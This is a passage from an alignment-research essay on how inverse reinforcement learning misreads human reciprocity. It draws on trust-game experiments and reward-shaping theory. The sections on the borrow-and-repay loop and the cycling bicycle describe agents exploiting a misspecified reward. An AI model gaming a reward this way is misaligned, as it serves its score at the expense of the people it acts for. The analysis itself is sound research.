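Cox recruited students at the University of Arizona and had different groups play three games. In the first, 32 pairs played the ordinary investment game. In the second, 30 pairs played by the same rules, except that receivers could not return anything. In the third, senders made no decision. The 32 receivers started with sums that matched those from the investment game, without knowing where the sums had come from, and could give some of the extra money to a partner who had started with less. Participants collected their earnings from mailboxes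 that they opened with lettered keys, so neither their partners nor the experimenters could connect a decision with a person.

In the investment game, receivers gave back $4.94 on average, but only $2.06 when nobody had chosen to send them the money. The gap was clearest after large transfers. Five out of 13 receivers returned at least $10 when a sender had given them $30, compared with one out of 13 when nobody had chosen to send the $30. Cox also found that senders passed on $5.97 when receivers could repay them and $3.63 when they couldn't, so some of the senders' generosity depended on expecting a return.

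Cox's comparison separates concern for the other person from a response to what that person did. A learner that saw only the investment game could wrongly attribute the whole $4.94 to concern for the sender. Such concern does explain part of it, because 13 of the 32 receivers gave money to a partner who had done nothing for them. The evidence for reciprocity was weaker than the averages suggest. A one-tailed test of the two averages gave a p-value of 0.018, a test based on ranks gave 0.061, and a test that compared the full distributions found no significant difference.

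Later studies have confirmed the result for senders but not the one for receivers. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated all three games with online workers and a $1 stake. Senders again passed on more when receivers could repay them. Receivers returned $0.63 after a sender had trusted them and gave $0.54 when nobody had, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

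The study by Mayo and colleagues was too small to rule out an effect as large as Cox's. They found a gap of $0.09, with a standard error of roughly $0.14, while Cox's gap of $2.88 would shrink to about $0.29 with stakes a tenth of the size. About half of the workers who started dropped out before the end. When Mayo and colleagues took waiting times and decision speeds into account, they found weak signs of reciprocity.

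Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran the games with Americans on Prolific, another online platform, and got the same split. Senders behaved as Cox had reported, but receivers who got their money automatically did not return significantly less than those a sender had trusted. An earlier study, *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006), had people in Russia, South Africa and the United States each play several games, and attributed most of what receivers returned to unconditional kindness and only a small part to reciprocity.

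These results favour theory 1a more than its critics on LessWrong would expect. If people give nearly as much to a partner who never trusted them as to one who did, then much of what they return comes from ordinary concern for someone who has less money, and a learner that infers this concern is correct. A policy chooser who values only money would give nothing to a partner who had no decision to make.

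### Trust that nobody chose

A simpler trust game gives clearer evidence of reciprocity. The first mover can end the game with a safe payoff for both players or trust the second mover, who then either shares a larger sum or keeps most of it. In *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) compared this game with a version in which the first mover had to trust. The second mover had the same options and payoffs in both versions, so a second mover who cared only about how much each player ended up with should have behaved the same way in both.

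In the voluntary version, 17 of 27 first movers chose to trust. When first movers had no choice, only about a third of second movers shared the money. McCabe and colleagues concluded that models based only on outcomes could not explain their data. Comparing the two versions separates concern about outcomes from a response to the other person's intentions.

Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, found nearly the same pattern. In their game, both players got $10 if the first mover opted out. If the first mover trusted, the second mover could either cooperate, giving the first mover $15 and keeping $25, or keep all $40. When the first mover chose to trust, 21 of 33 second movers cooperated (64 per cent). When a coin flip replaced the first mover's choice, seven of 20 cooperated (35 per cent). When the other person had no move and the second mover just chose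 between the two divisions, eight of 24 chose the cooperative one (33 per cent).

An inverse reinforcement learner can't explain such results with a single bonus for cooperating. We can model the second movers as one Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.05 per dollar, although a mixture of people who always cooperate and people who never do would fit equally well. Cooperating costs $15. The learner needs a bonus of about $26 to explain why 21 out of 33 cooperated after being trusted, but only about $2 to explain why 15 out of 44 cooperated when nobody had chosen to trust them. It can fit both figures only if its description of the state includes how the second mover came to have the choice, and it would then infer that people value returning trust.

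In another treatment, Cox and Deck made the first mover's intentions uncertain. The computer had a one-in-four chance of reversing the first mover's choice, and the second mover could not tell whether it had. Of the 20 second movers who got to choose, 11 (55 per cent) still cooperated. This is not significantly below 64 per cent, so people seemed willing to give the first mover the benefit of the doubt, but with only 20 people, a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

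People might repay a driver out of reciprocity even if he gave them a lift because he wanted $100. Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, tested whether a similar motive weakens reciprocity by varying the chance that the second mover in a trust game would be able to give anything back. When that chance is high, the first mover may be acting in the hope of a reward. The results suggest that this hope did not make the act seem less kind or reduce what second movers gave in return.

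Some apparent reciprocity may come from being watched. Cox and Deck, in *Reciprocal Motives*, compared 11 treatments with 692 participants and found that positive reciprocity depended on social distance but not on how much money was at stake. Second movers cooperated less when procedures hid their decisions from the experimenters as well as from their partners. A person who cooperates to avoid the experimenter's disapproval is not making an unenforced repayment, because the disapproval is a penalty for defaulting. Being watched cannot explain all of the reciprocity, because Cox hid decisions from everyone in his 2004 experiment and still found a gap.

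All of these comparisons assume that a person brings the same motives to each game, so that the difference in behaviour isolates one motive. A referee of Cox's paper objected that each game might bring a different norm or rule of thumb to mind. *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game* (Detemple, 2024) reports that participants, when asked, described the same game in very different ways, and that the order of play mattered. If a receiver sees one game as a loan and another as a windfall, the difference in behaviour reflects those views as well as reciprocity.

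### Keeping one's word

Dana promised to pay, but the receivers in most trust games did not. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies what a promise adds. One player could take a safe payoff for both players or leave the outcome to a partner, who could then act in both players' interest or only in his own. The article's supplement describes treatments with no communication, treatments in which the partner could first send a message, and treatments in which the first player wrote instead. The safe payoff was $5 each in some treatments and $7 in others.

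Promises made trustworthy behaviour more common. Charness and Dufwenberg had also asked the players what they expected of each other, and they attributed the effect to guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of another person's expectations. A promise raises those expectations, so breaking it brings more guilt. On this explanation, a person repays because the creditor expects the money, and would feel less need to repay a creditor who had already written it off.

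Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises mainly to avoid disappointing others. Players exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave some of them new partners. A new partner might have high hopes because another player had made them a promise. If that were the motive, a promise made by someone else should have increased players' cooperation as much as their own promise did, but it did not make them more cooperative. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their own promises for its own sake, although later experiments have not settled the disagreement.

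Vanberg's conclusion is closer to what a standard learner infers about Dana than any of the trust-game results are. A preference for keeping one's word is much like a repayment bonus or a default penalty, except that it applies only to debts the person has promised to repay.

The desire to impress an observer does not seem to explain the effect of promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with procedures that stopped the experimenters from learning who had done what, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

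Evidence from real debts is harder to interpret because lenders can usually punish default. In *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) worked with customers of an Islamic bank in Indonesia who were late with their payments. Some received a text message stating that it is an injustice not to repay a debt when one can. The message lowered delinquency by 4.4 percentage points, from 66 per cent, and the researchers used other messages to rule out a simple reminder effect. Customers still faced the usual consequences of default, but the message changed how some of them acted without changing those consequences.

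A moral motive explains the effect better than policy choice does. The bank had already decided to lend, and a text message could not change what it had foreseen. A borrower who was already following her best policy would therefore have had no new reason to pay. The study does not show whether the customers who responded cared about the bank, about fairness, or about being good Muslims.

### Reciprocity or policy choice?

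The trust experiments show that some people cooperate only when another person has chosen to trust them. Reciprocity explains this, but Cox and Deck's payoffs show that policy choice does too.

Suppose that a first mover can foresee what the second mover would do, and is right with probability p. She trusts those whom she expects to cooperate and takes the safe $10 otherwise. The two policies are then worth the following amounts to the second mover:

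- Cooperating: 25p + 10(1 − p)
- Taking everything: 40(1 − p) + 10p

Cooperating is the better policy when p is above two-thirds. If a coin decides whether the second mover gets a turn, her policy doesn't affect her chance of getting one, and taking everything earns her $15 more when she does. A policy chooser who values only money would therefore cooperate with a perceptive first mover and take everything after a coin flip, and so would someone who likes to repay trust.

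The treatment with random reversals does not separate the two motives either. If the first mover foresees the second mover's policy perfectly but the computer reverses one choice in four, a cooperator expects 0.75 × $25 + 0.25 × $10 = $21.25, while someone who would take everything expects 0.25 × $40 + 0.75 × $10 = $17.50. Cooperating is still the better policy, and a reciprocator who gave the first mover the benefit of the doubt would also cooperate.

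Vanberg's result also fits both a preference for keeping promises and policy choice. A person who always keeps her own promises can get others to believe them, but keeping someone else's promises does nothing for her credibility, so a policy chooser has no reason to do it.

But the players' anonymity is a serious objection to explaining any of these experiments by policy choice. They were strangers who could not see or hear each other, so a first mover could do little better than guess what the second mover would do. When p is one-half, cooperating is worth $17.50 and taking everything is worth $25. A policy chooser who cared only about money and believed the game was anonymous would take everything. Most of the trusted second movers did not, which suggests that they valued something besides money.

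A defender of policy choice could reply that people settle on their policies in ordinary life, where others can often read them, and do not work out new ones for a laboratory. Similarly, when Dana has to treat all drivers alike, she pays even those who guess at random. The reply is plausible, but if a person keeps repaying where she can see that her policy brings her nothing, it is hard to explain how she differs from someone who values repaying.

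Another possible reply is that first movers base their expectations on how people generally behave, and that a second mover reasons much like everyone else. Each second mover would get $25 if all of them cooperated and first movers knew it, but only $10 if all of them took everything, because nobody would trust them. A second mover who thinks of herself as deciding for everyone who reasons as she does would therefore cooperate. Whether she is entitled to think this way depends on which other people's choices would change along with hers, which functional decision theory leaves open.

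None of these experiments alone can separate reciprocity from policy choice, because none varied how well the first mover could foresee repayment while keeping the kindness of the trust the same. They do show that policy choice can't explain why people give money to partners who had no decision to make, and that concern for outcomes can't explain why the students in Cox and Deck's experiments cooperated more after someone had chosen to trust them.

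Economists usually tried to explain these results by adding the other player's payoff to a player's utility function, while still assuming that players look ahead and maximise that function. An inverse reinforcement learner does the same. In *Sentiments, Conduct, and Trust in the Laboratory*, Smith and Wilson (2013) object that when a theory's main prediction fails, all of its assumptions should be open to question, including that people choose acts for the sake of outcomes.

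Smith and Wilson prefer an account they find in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In this account, people learn rules of behaviour from the approval and disapproval of those around them, and act on those rules. A passer-by who helps an elderly person across the road wants to help that person, not to feel satisfied at having helped. Similarly, a receiver may return money because she has learned to treat people who trust her this way, without weighing the sender's gain or calculating which policy pays best. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would still model her rule as a reward for returning the money.

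## What happens when the learned value is applied to new situations?

A wrong account of why Dana repays does little harm if its only use is to predict what she will pay drivers like those in the data, but it does more harm when an assistant uses the inferred reward function to make choices for her in other situations.

Suppose Dana lets an assistant handle her money and travel. The assistant uses values that a Boltzmann learner with β = 0.05 inferred from watching her repay $100 debts. It counts money dollar for dollar and adds a $159 bonus whenever she repays. A second assistant instead applies the default penalty, subtracting $159 whenever she leaves a debt unpaid. Both choose the act with the highest expected return. The table compares their choices with what Dana, a policy chooser who cares only about money, would do herself. Each figure shows the value of the recommended act relative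 to the alternative.

| Situation | Repayment bonus of $159 | Default penalty of $159 | Money-minded policy chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perceptive driver whom she promised $100 | Pays ($59 against $0) | Pays (−$100 against −$159) | Pays (a policy worth $810 against $100) |
| A driver who helps everyone and asks for $100 afterwards | Pays ($59 against $0) | Pays (−$100 against −$159) | Keeps the money ($0 against −$100) |
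| A worthless lift for $100 | Accepts, then pays ($59 against $0) | Declines ($0 against −$100) | Declines ($0 against −$100) |
| A driver who forgives the $100 debt | Would rather pay ($59 against $0) | Accepts the gift ($0 against −$100) | Accepts the gift ($0 against −$100) |
| A secret that she could sell for $100 | Sells it ($100 against $0) | Sells it ($100 against $0) | Keeps it if she heard it only because she would keep it |

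The learner's data contains only the situation in the first row, where all three agree. A designer who tested the assistants on more breakdowns of the same kind would find nothing wrong with either.

### Four new cases

The driver who helps everyone picks Dana up without considering whether she would pay. On arrival he mentions that most people give him $100. Dana gets the lift whatever her policy is, so paying him only costs her money. If the learned reward function treats his request as a debt, both assistants pay, because neither assistant's reward depends on why he stopped.

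In the next case, a driver offers to take Dana round the block and back for $100, a trip worth nothing to her. An assistant with the bonus accepts, because paying at the end scores $159 and costs $100, a gain of $59 by its own measure. Dana loses $100 each time. The assistant with the penalty declines, because the penalty gives it no reason to take on a debt.

The assistants also disagree when a driver tells Dana to forget about the money. Not paying saves her $100, but she can't earn the bonus, so the assistant with the bonus would insist on paying.

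The learner could have discovered this difference between the bonus and the penalty from more varied data. If β is 0.05, Dana would turn down a worthless lift about 5 per cent of the time under the bonus and about 99 per cent of the time under the penalty. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the penalty by about 20, and so does one debt that she lets a driver forgive. Similarly, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* observes that combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity of the inferred reward. But the extra data would only move the learner from one wrong explanation to another, since Dana feels no guilt about defaulting either.

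The last case involves a secret rather than a debt. A friend of Dana's buys his stock from a cheap wholesaler, and knowing the wholesaler's name would save her $1,000. He will tell her only if he expects her to keep it secret, and he judges this correctly 90 per cent of the time. One of his competitors would pay her $100 for the name, and her friend would never find out. A policy of keeping the secret is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 to her, and a policy of selling it is worth 0.1 × $1,100 = $110, so she keeps it. She would sell the name if her friend had revealed it regardless of what he expected her to do.

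Both assistants sell the secret in either case. The learner explained Dana's repayments by inferring that she values repaying debts, and selling a secret leaves no debt unpaid. Dana actually repays because others help people who would honour their trust. That is also a reason to keep the secret, but the learner never inferred it.

A designer could replace "repaying a debt" with a broader category such as "keeping a commitment". The bonus would then cover the secret too, though only up to a price of $159, and the assistant would also keep secrets that the friend had told everyone. It would also have a reason to make pointless commitments, since it would get the bonus for keeping them. The designer can't determine from Dana's payments how broad the category should be, because "repaying drivers", "repaying debts" and "keeping one's word" all describe them equally well.

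### Paying too much and keeping too few commitments

So the learned reward makes an assistant repay people when nobody's trust depended on it, and leaves it unreliable in commitments that the learner has not seen. The unreliability costs more in these examples. Dana loses $100 by paying the driver who helps everyone, but being known to sell secrets costs her $790 per secret, the difference between $900 and $110. Other sums would give other results, but overpaying costs at most the amount someone asks for, while being distrusted can cost a person everything that trust would have brought her.

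If the learned bonus or penalty is a flat $159, a stranger who cleaned Dana's windscreen at a red light could ask for up to $159 and get it, but no more. If the learner has fitted debts of different sizes, the inferred bonus equals the debt plus about $59. An assistant with that reward has no upper limit and would pay the stranger $5,000 as readily as $5.

The overpayment looks less serious in two cases. If Dana can't tell which drivers choose their passengers, her best policy may be to pay them all, which is what the assistants do. And if a borrower would feel guilty about leaving a helpful driver with nothing, the assistant with the penalty acts correctly. The trust experiments suggest that many borrowers are more like this than like Dana. The assistant with the bonus is harder to defend, since few people would take an unnecessary ride for the pleasure of paying for it. A designer would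 probably notice a faulty bonus sooner than a faulty penalty.

Adding examples of drivers who help everyone does not necessarily improve the learner. Suppose they make up half the data, and the learner's description of the situation does not distinguish them from perceptive drivers. Dana pays the perceptive drivers 95 per cent of the time and never pays the others, so she pays 47.5 per cent of the time overall. With β at 0.05, the inferred bonus drops from $159 to about $98. An assistant that maximises this reward never repays a $100 debt, because paying is worth −$2 and keeping the money is worth $0. It no longer pays drivers who would help Dana anyway, but perceptive drivers will nearly always leave her at the roadside, so the value of her policy with them falls from $810 to $100.

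The learner could avoid this by recording whether each driver was perceptive and inferring a bonus for perceptive drivers only. The assistant would then treat both kinds of driver as Dana does. It would still go round the block with a perceptive driver, and still sell the friend's secret.

Knowing about the learner could also change how Dana behaves. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, an online post about Newcomb's problem, considers an agent who normally takes one box but knows that a learner is watching. If the learner will later control much more money than the boxes hold, she does better to take both, so that it doesn't conclude that she dislikes money. The post warns that such a learner could make people less cooperative with each other. Dana faces a similar choice. Becoming someone who keeps the money costs her $710 per breakdown, so she gains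 only if each breakdown in the data would otherwise lead the assistant to make at least eight needless payments of $100.

### The borrow-and-repay loop

An assistant with the bonus has no reason to stop after one trip round the block. Ten trips leave Dana $1,000 poorer and raise the assistant's score by $590. A cash loan raises the score more than a single trip does. If Dana borrows $100 from a friend and returns it immediately, she has as much money as before, but the assistant's score rises by the full $159.

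Discounting later rewards doesn't prevent the loop. Suppose accepting a lift and paying for it each take one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The assistant then values an endless series of worthless lifts at 59γ/(1 − γ²), or about $2,935, compared with the $1,000 Dana gets from a lift she needs. If it had to choose between them, it would choose the endless lifts round the block.

Engineers ran into loops like this when they tried to speed up reinforcement learning. An algorithm learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius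 of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. Moving right then gives 2 and moving back gives -1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever yields more total reward than reaching the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for touching the ball, so it stands next to the ball and touches it repeatedly without trying to score.

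The repayment bonus has the same fault as the bicycle's reward. It rewards the agent for getting out of debt but doesn't penalize it for getting into debt, so the agent gains net reward by borrowing and then repaying.

People who teach with rewards seem to use them to communicate whether an action was correct, rather than expecting the learner to collect as much reward as it can. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* compared these two accounts in two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, and the first fitted people's feedback better. A designer might similarly treat the repayment bonus as a record that paying was the right act in that situation, and so refuse to let an assistant collect it. That would prevent the loop, but the assistant could not learn from the record what to do about a secret.

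### What a potential-based bonus would change

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can be added without changing the optimal policy. These are potential shaping terms, which have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Earlier, adding such a term to a reward that already included Dana's repayment bonus turned the bonus into a default penalty. The question now is whether the whole bonus could itself take this form.

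In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions still add 3 to the bicycle's reward for each move to the right, but now subtract 3 for each move to the left. A trip back and forth has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potentials to those in physics, where the energy needed to move between two places depends only on the start and end points. Similarly, the extra rewards along a sequence of T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in between cancel. Without discounting, the total around any closed loop is zero.

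The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes only a few lines. Start with the equation that defines Q∗ and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right then gives

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This has the same form as the original equation, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q∗ − Φ in place of Q∗. So Q∗ − Φ is the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every act in state s by the same amount, so the best act stays the same.

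In Dana's case, let the state of owing money have a potential of −$159 and every other state zero, ignoring discounting for now. Taking on a debt then costs $159 and getting out of one earns $159. The trip round the block comes to −$159 + $159 − $100 = −$100, so the assistant declines it. The cash loan earns nothing, so the assistant no longer gains by repeatedly entering and leaving debt.

The learned value also no longer explains Dana's repayments. If the encounter ends when she walks away with the money, she is no longer in the state of owing, so she also earns $159 by defaulting. Paying is worth $159 − $100 = $59 and keeping the money is worth $159, so keeping it is better by $100, the same as with no bonus.

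Dana would still collect the $159 if the designer counted her as in debt after she defaults. Suppose default leaves her owing money for ever and γ is 0.99. Each step she spends in debt then changes her reward by 0.99 × (−$159) + $159 = $1.59. After discounting, these amounts add up to $159, so she earns the same sum by defaulting as by paying, but in instalments. If there is no discounting, the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of zero, so she collects the whole $159 when she gets there.

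No choice of potentials avoids this result. To explain Dana's repayments, a bonus must make repaying better than keeping the money, but a potential-based bonus never changes which act is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent could have control over which of the remaining states it reaches next. So an incorrect repayment bonus will make an assistant choose wrongly in some possible situation, though perhaps not in one it will encounter.

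But a learner can't use this theorem as a test for false values. Reward shaping starts with a reward function that the engineer knows to be correct, so any change in the best policy is a mistake. An inverse reinforcement learner doesn't start with the correct function. If Dana really enjoyed repaying, that enjoyment would change her best policy, and it would not be potential-based either.

The default penalty isn't potential-based, but it creates no loop because it never rewards anything. It can, however, make an assistant too cautious about borrowing. Suppose a lift is worth $110 to Dana, the debt would be $100, and there is a 20 per cent chance that she will lose her wallet on the way and be unable to pay. Counting only money, she gains $110 − 0.8 × $100 = $30 on average by taking the lift. The assistant also subtracts 0.2 × $159 = $31.80 for the possible default, so it values the lift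 at −$1.80 and turns it down.

### Learning rewards that depend only on the state

Designers could let the learner assign rewards only to states, not to acts. It then couldn't assign a bonus to the act of repaying. This restriction also rules out most shaping, because a shaping reward depends on both the state where a move starts and the state it leads to.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) sought rewards that would still work after a change in the environment's dynamics, meaning what each act leads to. An IRL algorithm can recover a reward function that contains shaping fitted to the old dynamics, which may mislead an agent under the new ones. Fu and colleagues tested restricting the learner to rewards that depend only on the state. They proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, this learner recovers a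 true state-only reward up to a constant.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator can't tell apart from the demonstrator's. The discriminator scores each step by g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the learned reward and h is a separate potential that absorbs any shaping, keeping it out of g.

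In one experiment, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. The demonstrations went round a wall on the left, but in the test the way past was on the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In each changed environment, they trained a new policy on each learned reward. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the true reward and transferred one that GAIL, an imitation method, had learned from the original demonstrations. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates entire trajectories. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

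| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and acts | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and acts | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL with a state-only reward did almost as well as training on the true reward. A reward that could also depend on actions encouraged the point to follow its old path into the wall. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned a new gait, crawling on its hind legs, but scored only about 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward. GAN-GCL failed both with and without the state-only restriction, so the restriction was not enough by itself.

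Restricting the reward to states could also make imitation worse when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with rewards on states and acts but only 892 with state-only rewards. The demonstrator scored 1,811. On three other tasks, the restriction lowered scores much less.

Later methods built on these results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi et al., 2019) added an empowerment term and reported better transfer than earlier IRL methods when an environment's dynamics or structure changed. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists further successors, including one that needs less data and generalises to unseen environments, and another that handles noisy, high-dimensional systems better. The guarantee still requires the true reward to depend only on the state, as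 *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also names this as an assumption of AIRL and proposes another way to make rewards transferable.

Dana seems to meet that condition, because she cares only about money and a state can record how much of it she has. But the experiments by Fu and colleagues also had a correct behavioural model. Their demonstrators were policies trained to maximise a hidden reward, as the learner assumed. Only the maze or the ant's body changed between training and testing. Dana's payments do not maximise any reward for having money in the way the learner assumes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

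### The value of having settled a debt

A learner restricted to states compares the states that Dana's two acts lead to. If she pays, she has settled the debt but has $100 less than if she keeps the money and leaves the debt unpaid. Since she pays, the learner infers that having settled the debt is worth at least $100 to her. If the state recorded only her money, the learner would again infer that she dislikes money.

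The restriction therefore moves the false value from the act of paying to the state that follows it. Whether this removes the loop depends on what information about debts the state includes. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learner values the relevant state at $1.59 per step, or $159 if Dana stays there forever. Suppose also that default leaves her in debt permanently.

| What the state records | What the learner thinks Dana values | Worthless lifts the assistant accepts |
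|---|---|---|
| Whether she owes anything now | Owing nothing | None |
| Whether she has never borrowed, is in debt, or has settled her last debt | Having settled a debt | One |
| How many debts she has settled | Each additional debt settled | Every one on offer |

If the state records only whether Dana owes anything now, someone who has never borrowed is in the same state as someone who has paid everything back. The assistant then behaves much as it would with a default penalty. It declines the worthless lift, and it accepts forgiveness if the state treats a forgiven debt as no longer owed.

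If the state distinguishes people who have settled a debt from people who never had one, the assistant takes one trip round the block, paying about $99 after discounting for a state worth about $156. It then stops, because a second trip would put Dana back in debt for a step and cost another $100 without leading to a better state. If the state instead counts settled debts, every trip gains the assistant about $57, so the loop returns even though no act is rewarded.

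The first description is clearly the best of the three, and a sensible designer might choose it without thinking about loops. But if the request from the driver who helps everyone counts as a debt, an assistant that values owing nothing would pay him $100. It would also sell the name of the friend's wholesaler.

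## How far can a wrong model of choice distort the learned reward?

Every behavioural model is wrong about people in some way, and even a small mistake about how people choose may lead to a large mistake about what they value. Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes the standard models of IRL can tolerate, using a framework they introduced in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and later extended. These models tolerate very few mistakes, and they do not tolerate wrongly assuming that Dana chooses act by act.

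### When a mistake is harmless

In this framework, a behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The demonstrator has a true reward function R∗ and behaves according to g, so the learner observes the policy g(R∗). The learner assumes that people behave according to f, and settles on a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under f:

f(R_H) = g(R∗).

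If f and g differ, the learner's model is misspecified. The equation assumes unlimited data, so more observations would not remove any error in R_H. In Dana's case, the policy g(R∗) is to pay 95 per cent of the time, f is the Boltzmann model, and R_H contains the repayment bonus.

R_H doesn't have to equal R∗, because many differences between reward functions have no effect on what anyone should do. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one also requires them to rank all the other policies the same way. The ranking matters when a planner cannot find the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

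The model f is robust to misspecification with g, by either standard, if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. So whatever the demonstrator values, the learner ends up with an equivalent reward function.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out.
- If f produces the same policy from two reward functions, they are equivalent. So the learner would also have succeeded if its model had been correct.
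- f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate include the third condition to exclude models that do well only by luck, even though the data come from g. A model might fail to distinguish two very different reward functions and still do well because g happens never to produce the one policy that would expose the problem.

### What the Boltzmann model can absorb

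By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β (Theorem 57 in Skalse and Abate's longer paper). The true β may even depend on the reward function, so that people with some values choose more carefully than people with others, but the demonstrator must still be Boltzmann-rational.

Only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the order of all policies: potential shaping, S′-redistribution, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate prove that the harmless alternatives to f are exactly those that make such a change to the reward function and then apply f. Shaping and redistribution don't change the Boltzmann policy. Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every Q∗ by 5, which has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by 5. So the only harmless alternatives are Boltzmann models with a different β.

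If a borrower values repaying at $159 and has a β of 0.05, but the learner assumes 0.01, the learner infers rewards that are five times too large for both money and repaying, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In Dana's case, the same change in β raised the inferred bonus from $159 to $394, because the learner had to count money dollar for dollar and couldn't scale all the rewards together. A designer who fixes the value of a dollar in advance therefore loses the only form of robustness the theorem provides.

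No value of β makes a Boltzmann model fit Dana's behaviour. Dana pays 95 per cent of the time, but for someone who cares only about money, the model's probability of paying never exceeds 50 per cent, which it approaches as β approaches zero.

Dana also fails the weaker standard, under which the Boltzmann model is robust to any demonstrator who gives every act some probability and gives the acts with the highest Q∗ the highest probability. This standard allows for many kinds of noise. For example, a person might slip more often when little is at stake, or choose among her inferior options at random. Dana fails it because her most probable act is the one with the lower Q∗.

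Theorem 57 applies to policy choosers because g can be any rule that maps rewards to policies, whatever the reasoning behind it. The theorem shows only that the learner would misread at least one reward function, so it might still get roughly the right answer for a policy chooser who really enjoyed repaying. We can check Dana's case directly. Paying is the best act under R_H, while keeping the money is the best act under her true reward function, so the two reward functions have different optimal policies.

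The other limit is that Skalse and Abate rank policies from best to worst in an ordinary MDP, where the driver cannot respond to what Dana would do later. They leave for future work environments in which someone predicts the agent's acts. We can therefore use their results to judge whether a learner recovers Dana's values, but not which policy would serve those values among drivers who can predict what the agent will do.

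### The optimality model

A learner that assumes perfect choices is worse off, because the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification (Theorem 58). By the stricter standard, the model fails even when it is correct, because someone who always takes the best act gives no information about how she ranks the others. The learner therefore cannot recover the order of her policies unless the environment has only one state and two acts.

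For the weaker standard, Skalse and Abate consider an optimality model in which the demonstrator chooses with equal probability among all the best acts, so that her policy shows exactly which acts are best. Suppose the learner always infers a reward function, R_H, that has the same best acts as the true one. The model then predicts the same behaviour from both. Since the learner chose R_H to match the demonstrator's actual behaviour, that behaviour must also match the model's prediction from her true reward function. If this holds whatever she values, she follows the model exactly, and the model was not misspecified.

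### How large the distortion is

Two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so Skalse and Abate also define a distance between them. To calculate it, they remove differences that don't affect the order of policies, scale both reward functions to the same size, and halve the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 for reward functions that order policies the same way and 1 for exact opposites. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from planning with one reward function in place of the other. Skalse and Abate consider a distance of 0.5 very large.

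We can apply this to Dana by imagining environments that contain one repayment decision and various purchases. Each repayment costs $100, and each purchase is a choice between two identical goods whose prices differ by $100. The decisions come up at random and don't affect one another. With β at 0.05, the learner correctly infers that Dana prefers the cheaper goods by $100. But it also infers that she prefers paying a debt to keeping the money by $59, when under her true reward function paying is worth $100 less than keeping the money.

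| Decisions in the environment | Distance between learned and true reward |
|---|---|
| One repayment | 1.00 |
| One repayment and one kind of purchase | 0.61 |
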